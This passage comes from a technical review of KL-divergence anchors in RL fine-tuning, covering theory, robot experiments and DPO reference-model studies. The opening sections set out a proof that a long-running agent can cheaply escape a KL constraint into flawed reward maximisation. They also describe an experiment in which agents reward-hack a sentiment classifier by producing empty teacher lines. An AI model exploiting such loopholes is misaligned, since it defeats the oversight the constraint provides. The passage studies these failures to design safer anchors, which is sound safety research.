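Cohen and colleagues also work out the minimum probability that a very careful model must assign to such behaviour. They study Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the human record. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and it loses weight relative to the others when it predicts badly. The predictor's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists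 use it as a model of open-minded prediction.

The theorem concerns the moment when some event happens for the first time. From then on, there is a policy that earns close to the highest achievable reward, and its total divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program in the mixture. Write a second program that makes the same forecasts until the event occurs, and afterwards forecasts that the person will act to maximise the agent's reward.
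2. The second program needs some extra code. If this comes to Δ bits, its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first program.
3. The two programs make identical forecasts until the event occurs, so the human record cannot favour one over the other.
4. This is true of every program in the mixture. When the event occurs, programs that forecast reward maximisation therefore hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight.
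5. The predictor thus gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. An agent that adopts this policy diverges from the predictor by at most Δ × log 2, or 0.69 nats per extra bit.

The agent incurs this penalty only once because the predictor treats the agent's actions as evidence about the person. After a few reward-maximising actions, it predicts more of them. The agent can also imitate the predictor until the event occurs, which uses none of its budget.

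The extra code has to specify the event, the reward function, a search routine and the number that determines when the search stops. That number is the target reward multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to the history so far. A long history makes it extremely small, but a short program can still specify it. If the history had a probability of around 2^−1,000,000, specifying the exponent would take about 20 bits plus some overhead, and roughly seven more bits would bring the target within 1% of the intended value.

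Suppose all the extra code came to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The switch would then use at most 693 nats. An agent that may diverge by an average of 0.01 nats per token can use 10,000 nats over a million tokens, far more than it needs. A chat model that starts afresh with 10 nats for each response has enough for only about 14 bits of code. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that run for a long time with one continuous history.

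More human data only slightly increases the agent's penalty for switching. The amount of data affects the limit on this penalty only indirectly. A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, and a more complex event takes more code to describe, so the limit rises, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. Their proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step, which can be simple to describe even when it is far in the future, because some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions.

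This result shows that such a policy exists, but not that a training run would find it. The policy is also harmful only if the reward is flawed enough that near-maximal reward means bad behaviour. Replacing KL with another measure of distance could be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on total variation distance, which measures the difference in probabilities without taking logarithms, only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of people. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that the agent never does anything the anchor rules out.

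### The silent-teacher experiment

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. Their anchor was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

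The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat, but it was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started to improve. They then gave the agent a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They trained four agents with the smaller budget and three with the larger one, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

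With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty, and the student fell silent too. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies in each episode. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more. They used much of their budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to continued silence, so each further empty line added very little divergence. The 10-nat agents could not produce silence every time, but they used almost their whole budget moving towards it.

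GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the one with the better teacher, and the one whose teacher was more complex or unpredictable:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

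The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so the lower average did not bring the teacher closer to the base model in this respect. For this kind of behaviour, the total budget matters more than the average per token.

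The experiment confirms that an agent can use part of its budget early to enter a simple pattern and then stay in it using almost no more. It gives weaker evidence that the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the model. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour permanent if the anchor shows it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly said nothing, but they did not measure the human rate. Mixtral's training text may also have included blank worksheets and dialogue templates, in which empty lines are normal.

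The experiment does not test the proof's claim that high-reward policies have short descriptions because a short program can state the reward and search for actions that maximise it. Silence has a short description because it is repetitive, and it happened to score well with this classifier. The experiment also does not show that novelty makes the problem worse, because the researchers did not compare familiar situations with unprecedented ones.

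### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the anchor with a pessimistic imitator, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced for a different purpose. Ordinary Bayesian prediction averages the forecasts of many candidate models of the person being imitated. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the well-supported candidates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to a person with the remaining probability.

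Suppose three equally supported candidates give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0.1%. Their average is 8.4%, so an agent anchored to the average could always take the action at a divergence of 2.5 nats. An agent anchored to the minimum, 0.1%, would need 6.9 nats. If one of the three gave the action zero probability, the minimum would also be zero, and no finite limit on divergence would permit the action.

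The guarantee follows from taking the minimum. If the true model of the person is among the candidates the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any limit on the first also holds for the second.

A parameter α sets the threshold for counting a candidate as well supported. The imitator keeps a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all candidates that are at least as likely. The chance that it ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's initial weight. A smaller α is therefore safer, but the imitator then keeps more candidates, which leads to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

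Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The test used about half a million candidate models of the employee. One of these simulations ran for 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which would have needed a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the cases that needed a recommendation, and no client ever quit.

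The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than this. The cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help are proven to have a finite sum, so requests become rarer over time. But with the travel agency's settings and equal initial weights, the bound on that sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway, so the bound does not limit how often the imitator would ask.

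The general version of the imitator is intractable because it must track weights for an enormous set of programs. It also requires that set to include the true model of the person, a sensible choice of α and a person available to answer. Frequent requests for help could make it impractical for writing text. If the candidates' token probabilities overlapped by 99% at each step, the imitator would finish a 500-token response without asking for help only about 0.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that a penalty strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

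### Partial substitutes

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable way to approximate the pessimistic imitator. Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines several existing models. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and compares the probabilities that all the models give it. It is more likely to accept the response when the lowest of these probabilities are close to the average. If it accepts nothing after a set number of attempts, it gives no answer.

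Kalai and colleagues' algorithm follows nearly the same rule as the pessimistic imitator in one special case, though they do not present it as a version of the imitator. If the algorithm makes a single attempt and considers only the lowest probability, it outputs each response with exactly the smallest probability that any model gives it. However, it works with a fixed handful of models and whole responses, while the imitator updates the weights of its candidates as it learns and chooses one action at a time. The developer has to specify how many of the safest models to count, and the probability of an unsafe response is at most the number of attempts multiplied by the average risk of those models. The main practical limit is that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long responses, in which case the algorithm rarely answers.

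In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) have an agent ask a mentor for help when its situation is unlike those it has seen before, rather than when models disagree. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall falls by less than half over the first million steps, ignoring constants. The method also produces an agent that acts for itself, so developers would need to do further work to turn it into an anchor.

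An ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same task, could replace the imitator's set of candidates and might be easier to use. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. If every network is confident in the same wrong action, taking the minimum does not reveal the error. Experiments with robot anchors suggest that this is a real danger.

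### Anchors that are too sure of themselves

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* describes the opposite failure, in which the anchor leaves too little probability on unfamiliar behaviour. A robot's action is often a set of continuous numbers, such as joint movements, and a cloned policy typically uses a neural network to predict the centre and width of a bell curve for each number. Training fits both to the demonstrations, but the data don't determine the width in states the demonstrations don't cover. In the paper's measurements, the width shrank almost to zero in those states, where a wide curve would have better reflected the lack of data.

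For one action dimension, the divergence between the agent's bell curve and the anchor's is

log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

where μ and σ are the centre and width of the agent's curve, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the anchor's. Suppose the two widths are equal and the agent would do better to move its centre by 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 nats if the width is 0.1, 50 nats if it is 0.01, and 5,000 nats if it is 0.001. The anchor's pull on the agent also grows with 1/σ₀², so one unfamiliar state can dominate a training update. The anchor's centre is often a poor guess in such states, which means that the penalty pulls hardest towards the least reliable advice.

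The researchers tried several simple repairs. Rewarding the anchor for randomness during its own training still left its distributions narrow in many unfamiliar states and wide in scattered others. Penalising large network weights did not fix the widths either. Heavier-tailed distributions reduced the explosion, but agents anchored to them learned nothing useful on two robot-hand tasks. Setting a minimum width prevents infinite penalties, but it gives the agent no way to tell which of the anchor's suggested actions are reliable.

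Their solution was a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that bases each prediction on the similarity between the current state and the stored demonstrations. It predicts a narrow distribution around the expert's actions when the state is close to the demonstrations. The distribution widens to a default far from them, so the penalty there is weak and the agent can explore.

They tested it on a simulated five-fingered hand with 28 degrees of freedom, which had to open a door or rotate a pen. The agent was given 25 demonstrations of each task and received a reward only for completing it. On the door task, it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many. On the pen task, the new method matched or beat the alternatives.

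A further test on the door task compared anchors that differed only in how their widths were set. They all had the same centres, which on their own opened the door about 80% of the time. Agents trained with widths from neural networks, including ensembles, succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With widths from the Gaussian process, success reached nearly 100%. The neural-network anchors had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum did not prevent the failure. An anchor whose centres work well on their own can therefore produce a much worse agent if its widths are too narrow in the wrong places.

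A Gaussian process becomes slower as the number of demonstrations grows. On a simulated running task, one round of training took 12 seconds with a neural-network anchor and 47 seconds with a Gaussian process that stored 15,000 data points. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) instead requires a cloned policy that returns to a default distribution outside its data, and a specially designed neural network can approximate this behaviour. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), Scherer, Watson and colleagues used such a network as the anchor for a small policy that adjusts the actions of pi-0.5, a large robot model. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks. The method also derives its reward from the cloned policy, so the result does not show how much the anchor's uncertainty contributed.

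### What an unseen action should be worth

A learned anchor can thus be too permissive or too strict in unfamiliar states, and the same missing data can cause either problem. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for a simple case that make the choice between a stricter and a more permissive anchor explicit. Ordinary cloning estimates an action's probability as the number of times the demonstrator took it divided by the number of visits to that state. The paper's Bayesian alternative adds one imaginary observation of each possible action to the data.

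Suppose a state has five possible actions, and the demonstrator visited it ten times without choosing the fifth. Cloning gives that action a probability of zero, so an agent anchored to the clone can never take it. The Bayesian estimate of its probability is 1 in 15, and an agent that always took the action would diverge from this anchor by 2.7 nats. After 1,000 visits without the action, the estimate would fall to 1 in 1,005 and the divergence would rise to 6.9 nats.

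If the demonstrator never takes an action in ten visits, we cannot tell whether they avoid it on principle or take it rarely. Someone who takes it on 5% of visits has about a 60% chance of not taking it in ten. Cohen and colleagues worry that the Bayesian anchor lets an optimiser routinely take an action the demonstrator avoids on principle. Wagenmaker and colleagues worry that cloning misses a rare action that the agent needs.

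The paper proves that a cloned policy can miss actions that are necessary to match the demonstrator, and that mixing in the Bayesian estimate restores them without a significant loss in initial performance. In practice, the method adds noise to the recorded actions where an ensemble of predictors disagrees. The resulting policies proposed actions on three simulated robot tasks, and a value estimate learned from 1,000 attempts was used to choose among the proposals. Success rates were 74%, 75% and 52%, compared with 59%, 70% and 45% for ordinary cloning. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere did slightly better on the second task, at 78%, but worse on the other two.

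These experiments examine the model as a starting point and source of exploration, where extra variety mainly risks some wasted attempts. A developer could explore with a broad policy and penalise departures from a stricter one, but the penalty would then discourage the agent from keeping unusual actions that exploration had shown to be useful. The pessimistic imitator asks a person for help instead of guessing because this provides the missing information about what people would do.

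## Language-model experiments that swap one anchor for another

To isolate the anchor's effect, an experiment has to compare runs that share the same starting weights, training data and reward, and differ only in the anchor. It should also tune β separately for each anchor, because the same β sets a different target with each one. Many comparisons fail the first condition because of a software default. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B both directly and after supervised fine-tuning, and its training code used a frozen copy of each run's starting model as the anchor. A difference between the two sets of runs could therefore come from the starting weights or from the anchor.

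### Weaker and stronger anchors in DPO

DPO allows a clean test because the response pairs can stay the same while the anchor changes. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran such a test on two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They trained each on about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4 and evaluated them with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for length. Both models are old and score low by current standards, but the comparison meets all the conditions above.

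They first kept each starting model as its own anchor and varied β:

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

Earlier projects had trained both models with β at 0.1, but both did better with a much weaker penalty. Halving the best value eliminated Tulu-2-7B's entire gain, and halving it again made the model produce degenerate text. Weaker penalties also made the token that ends a response much less likely, so answers became longer.

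Liu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B with two less informative anchors, again tuning β for each. One was the starting model without the prompt, which measures only how likely a response is as text. The other was the uniform distribution, which turns the penalty into an entropy bonus. The model scored 13.63 with the first and 12.84 with the second, compared with 16.25 with the ordinary anchor, and its answers were about twice as long under the uniform anchor. An anchor that uses the prompt therefore helped, even though the penalty that worked best with it was weak.

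Finally, they tried stronger models as anchors. The table gives the best score for each combination, with the β that produced it in brackets.

| Anchor | Anchor's own score | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 (0.01) | 10.46 (0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 (1.0) | 7.85 (1.0) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 (0.01) | 11.17 (1.0) |

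The strongest anchor was not the best one for Mistral-7B, and training Tulu-2-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its anchor made it worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger anchor helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, and that compatibility probably comes from a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. Mistral-7B fits this explanation, since it and its best anchor come from the same base model. Tulu-2-7B is weaker evidence because it derives from Llama 2, which uses a different tokeniser from Llama 3, and because its gain of 0.7 points is smaller than the sampling error, which is roughly one point for a score near 11% on 800 prompts. Four pairings are also too few to show what makes two models compatible.

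### How the anchor weights the training data

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, explain how a new anchor changes DPO training. For each pair, the gradient raises the agent's preference for the better response w over the worse response l in proportion to a weight:

weight = σ( β log[anchor(w)/anchor(l)] − β log[agent(w)/agent(l)] )

If the agent starts as a copy of the anchor, their log-ratios cancel and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls towards zero as the agent comes to prefer w more strongly than the anchor does. If the anchor is a different model, the weights are unequal from the first step. At β = 0.1, a pair's weight starts at 0.88 if the anchor's log-ratio is 20 nats higher than the agent's, and at 0.38 if it is 5 nats lower.

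A β of 1.0 may have worked best with the stronger anchors because a large β has a different effect when the anchor is another model. If an agent is its own anchor, a large β holds it near its starting point. With another model as the anchor, it concentrates training on pairs where the agent's preference for the better response is weaker than the anchor's, and the training signal fades once the two preferences are about equal. Some of Mistral-7B's gain may therefore have come from imitating a better model. Its final score of 20.25 was just below its anchor's 20.55.

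Pan and colleagues tested an anchor that contained no outside information. They ran preference training once, returned to the original weights, and trained again on the same pairs with the result of the first run as the anchor. They used Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models and tuned the settings for every method. The new anchor raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B gained only half a point.

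In theory, this change of anchor should add nothing that a smaller β could not. If both runs use DPO, with coefficients β₁ and β₂, the formula for the best policy gives

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

where β is the coefficient at which a single run with the original anchor would have the same best policy. Two runs at 0.1 therefore aim for the same policy as one run at 0.05. Since Pan and colleagues had already tuned β for ordinary DPO, the gain probably came from better weighting of the pairs during a short training run. An anchor can thus affect the result of real training even when it makes no new policy reachable in principle.

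### Several anchors at once

Developers can also penalise divergence from several models, in the hope of combining their strengths. With reverse KL, this can narrow the agent's range instead. Give each anchor i a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The total penalty is

Σ aᵢ KL(agent, anchorᵢ) = average of [ log agent(y) − Σ aᵢ log anchorᵢ(y) ]

where the average is over the agent's own responses y. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean, so the second term inside the brackets is log M(y), where

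M(y) = anchor₁(y)^a₁ × anchor₂(y)^a₂ × …

The values of M(y) add up to some number F, which is at most 1. Dividing by F makes M a proper distribution, and the penalty becomes

KL(agent, M/F) − log F

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that using several reverse-KL anchors is equivalent to using one anchor M, their rescaled geometric mean. The two penalties differ only by a term that does not depend on the agent. The best policy is proportional to M(y) × exp(reward(y)/β).

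Suppose two equally weighted anchors both give response A a probability of 0.6. The first gives the remaining 0.4 to B, and the second gives it to C. Their geometric mean is 0.6 for A and zero for B and C, so after rescaling, the combined anchor gives A a probability of 1. No reward can make the agent produce B or C, although each is common under one of the original anchors.

Forward KL averages over the anchors' responses instead. Its penalty is

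Σ aᵢ KL(anchorᵢ, agent) = KL(average of the anchors, agent) + a constant

and the average here is the ordinary arithmetic one. In the example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The agent can use all three. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* describes the two results as the intersection and the union of the anchors' supports.

Language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the intersection makes some responses very unlikely but does not exclude them. If two anchors give a response probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁸, the arithmetic mean is about 0.005 and the geometric mean, before rescaling, is 10⁻⁵. An earlier method by Le and colleagues, multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), approximates the reverse-KL solution with a harmonic mean, which here is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. A harmonic mean stays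 close to its smallest input, so one anchor can nearly rule out a response, much as a single candidate model can in the pessimistic imitator.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) compared single and combined anchors for the same small agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using seven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as anchors. On a safety dataset, six of the seven anchors, each used alone with DPO, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, a more general dataset, one method of combining anchors beat the single anchors, but the margin was small relative to the error bars. The original version of multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO) failed on this dataset within five training steps, perhaps because the responses were longer.

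Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of a single anchor matters little and that the anchor mainly keeps the text coherent. Liu and colleagues found large differences, but the two results may not contradict each other because the experiments measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui checked whether the trained model gave the better response in each test pair a higher probability per token, and did not judge the text the model wrote. Each run also had only 5,000 training pairs, enough for 100 or 200 updates, so the agents may not have changed enough for the anchor to matter much.

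### Averaging the weights of two anchors

Another way to combine models is to average their weights, which produces a single network called a model soup. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) tested a model soup as the anchor in reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. Both the standard method and SALSA started from the first copy and used the same reward model. The standard method also used that copy as the anchor, while SALSA used the average of the two. The researchers chose β separately for each method.

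GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers from the two methods. The table shows how often it preferred SALSA's:

| Starting model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.5% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |

This experiment is one of the cleanest anchor swaps in reinforcement learning, and its effect is small. The averaged anchor does better in all nine results, but the benchmarks are small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate of 54% is at most about two standard errors above 50%, and MT-Bench has only 80 two-part questions.

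The averaged model was also better before any reinforcement learning. As Chegini and colleagues moved from one set of weights towards the other, the average reward rose, peaked halfway and then fell. The experiment therefore shows that a slightly better anchor can produce a slightly better agent, but not whether the averaged anchor covered a wider range of behaviour. The results for combined penalties do not answer that question either, because averaging weights is different from averaging probabilities.

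### Anchors that have lost rare behaviours

Developers often compress a large model by training a small one on its output (knowledge distillation), and then train the small model on human preferences. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. Distillation tends to keep a model's common behaviours and lose its rare ones, which lowers what they call its recall. They say that when such a model is the anchor, the agent rarely samples the lost behaviours, and the penalty discourages it from making them more common when it does.

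The first test used two-dimensional points instead of text. The true distribution had eight equally common clusters, each a narrow bell curve, and one was the target. The reward peaked at 10 at the target's centre and fell with distance. A high-recall model approximated the true distribution with six bell curves. A low-recall model, distilled from the high-recall one, used either three or four.

In one illustration, distillation lowered the average log-probability the model gave true samples from −2.01 to −2.96. The average log-probability of the model's own samples under the target distribution fell from −34.8 to −51.5. Its samples were just as plausible overall, at −2.27 in both cases, so the loss would not have shown up in a check of output quality alone. The illustration used a distillation strength of 10, while the appendix gives 1.25 for the experiments, so the gap at the start of training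 may have been smaller.

Cha and Cho then compared two pipelines that ended with models of the same size. One distilled the six-curve model and then trained the result on the reward, while the other trained the six-curve model before distilling it. They varied β, the length of training and the algorithm (PPO, GRPO and two versions of DPO), and ran each setting with 20 random seeds. Training first gave higher rewards and more samples near the target in nearly all settings. With every algorithm except DPO on a fixed dataset, results also varied less between seeds when training came first. Longer training did not make up for distilling first. At β of 1 or more, the pipeline that distilled first sometimes covered the true distribution better overall, but only by spreading its samples widely, and it did not recover the target.

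The language-model version used SmolLM2, a family of small open models:

| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the true distribution | 1.7 billion | Ordinary pretraining |
| High-recall model | 360 million | Sampled from the 1.7-billion model at temperature 1.0 |
| Low-recall model | 135 million | Sampled from the 360-million model at temperature 0.95 |
| Source of the reward | 135 million | Sampled from the 360-million model at temperature 0.8 |

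Lower temperatures make sampling less random by favouring likely tokens. Each distillation used 10 million samples, all starting from the word "The". The reward increased with the probability that the last model in the table assigned to the text, up to a cap meant to discourage repetition. Both pipelines used β = 0.7 and three random seeds. Cha and Cho stopped training before the output collapsed into a few near-identical sentences.

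Training before distillation again gave higher rewards and output closer to the target with both PPO and DPO. Overall coverage was better with PPO but slightly worse with DPO. With PPO, even before it was distilled, the 360-million-parameter model beat the final model from the other pipeline, so the last compression step does not explain the advantage. The paper plots these results as trajectories instead of tabulating the scores, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

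These experiments support the practical advice better than the claim about anchors, because reversing the pipeline changes more than the anchor. It also changes the starting weights, the size of the model during reward training and the responses it samples. A cleaner test would start every run from the 135-million model and use the 360-million model as the anchor in half of them. Wu and Echarghaoui came closer to this design, using a small agent and anchors up to 28 times larger, and found little difference. However, their accuracy measure would not show whether the agent had recovered a rare behaviour.

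The SmolLM2 target was also not rare, because sampling at a low temperature favours text to which the larger model already assigns high probability, and distillation tends to preserve such text. Only the experiment with clusters tests whether an agent can recover a behaviour that its anchor has lost. Cha and Cho acknowledge that larger models, varied prompts and noisy human preferences could give different results.

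### Why DPO can stop before the ranking changes

Cha and Cho also give a mathematical reason why DPO fails with a low-recall anchor. If the anchor gives the preferred response w a tiny probability and the rejected response l a moderate one, they argue, the gradient almost vanishes and the agent cannot learn from the pair. But their calculation assumes that the agent already gives the two responses about equal probability. At the start of training, the agent is a copy of the anchor, so the weight on the pair is 0.5 however badly the anchor ranks it, and the gradient does not vanish.

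The limit appears later. Suppose the anchor makes l 100,000 times as likely as w. To rank them correctly, the agent has to raise its log-ratio by more than 11.5 nats. By the time it reaches even odds, the weight has fallen to the following values:

| β | Weight at the start | Weight at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

At β = 0.7, the value used in the SmolLM2 runs, the loss is close to zero and the gradient has almost vanished before the ranking flips. At β = 0.01, the gradient at that point is still nearly as large as it was at the start of training.

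Disagreement among labelers creates a firmer limit. If 90% of them prefer w, DPO's ideal solution raises the log-ratio by log(9)/β, or about 2.2/β. That is 22 nats at β = 0.1, enough to reverse the anchor's ranking, but only 3.1 nats at β = 0.7.

Liu and colleagues measured this gap in Mistral-7B on test pairs. At β = 0.1, the model had moved in the right direction relative to its anchor on 72% of pairs, but it gave the better response a higher probability on only 50%, up from 44% before training. At β = 0.005, the figures were 77% and 70%. The weaker penalty allowed far more rankings to flip, as expected from the weights. But flipping more rankings did not make the model's answers better, since its AlpacaEval score was lower at 0.005 than at 0.1.

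The argument about PPO needs a similar correction. Cha and Cho note that the penalty on a response becomes infinite as its probability under the anchor approaches zero. That is true only if the agent's own probability of giving the response stays fixed. At the start, the agent and the anchor give the response the same probability, so the penalty is zero. It grows as the agent makes the response more likely. In the experiment with clusters, an agent at β = 0.5 could make a point 22,000 times as likely as under the anchor with a penalty of 5, half the maximum reward. Whether that increase is enough depends on how rare the behaviour has become under the anchor.

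### Base and instructed models as anchors

A direct comparison would start several runs from the same weights and penalise some for diverging from the base model and others for diverging from the instructed model. Such tests seem to be rare. One difficulty is that an instructed model has already diverged from its base. If the two differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 50 nats before reinforcement learning begins. At β = 0.01, a run anchored to the base model would start with a penalty of 0.5 in reward, which the agent could reduce by losing some of its ability to follow instructions.

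Theory suggests that the better anchor depends on the task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a penalty towards a capable base model preserves diversity, but one towards a weak model can hold back learning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning itself makes output less diverse. It also shows, in a simplified choice problem, that an agent penalised towards its initial policy cannot end up more diverse than that policy. This limit applies among equally rewarded answers, because the best policy leaves their relative odds unchanged, but other rewards can increase diversity. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, rewarding the rarest response at β = 1 makes the three probabilities more even.

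The closest experiment to a direct swap comes from supervised learning. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, giving more weight to answer tokens to which a frozen reference model assigned higher probability. With the original model as the reference, average accuracy on three medical tests was 35.8%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Further runs started from the same weights but used references that had already been partly fine-tuned. Fine-tuning a reference on as few as 2,000 examples made it substantially less useful, and more examples made it worse still. This suggests that fine-tuning can remove useful information from a reference model. However, *PriFT* uses the reference to weight the training data, not to penalise divergence, so an anchor in reinforcement learning may behave differently.

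### Evidence about starting points

Several larger studies compare reinforcement learning from base and instructed models, but they cannot isolate the effect of the anchor because they vary the starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved copies during training. They applied reinforcement learning to some copies directly and to others after supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning improved both pass@1 and pass@32. After fine-tuning, it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, limits exploration.

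The final scores make that conclusion less clear. Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 substantially, so reinforcement learning had less room to improve it. For copies that had seen at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the two routes ended with similar pass@32. Fine-tuning alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one. On harder problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the pretraining data.

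The effect on general ability was more consistent. Across six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics, fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. An instructed model can therefore have lost some general ability before reinforcement learning begins, and a penalty for departing from that model would not encourage the agent to regain it.

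A higher score before reinforcement learning does not guarantee a better agent afterwards. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama3-8B experiments, scores after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model's score before reinforcement learning kept improving for up to four epochs on the same demonstrations, but its final score levelled off after two. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model raised its initial score well above the base model's but lowered its final score. Pass@k at large k predicted the outcome better than the initial score did, which fits the idea that a starting model's coverage matters more than its reliability.

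## Anchors that move: earlier checkpoints and running averages

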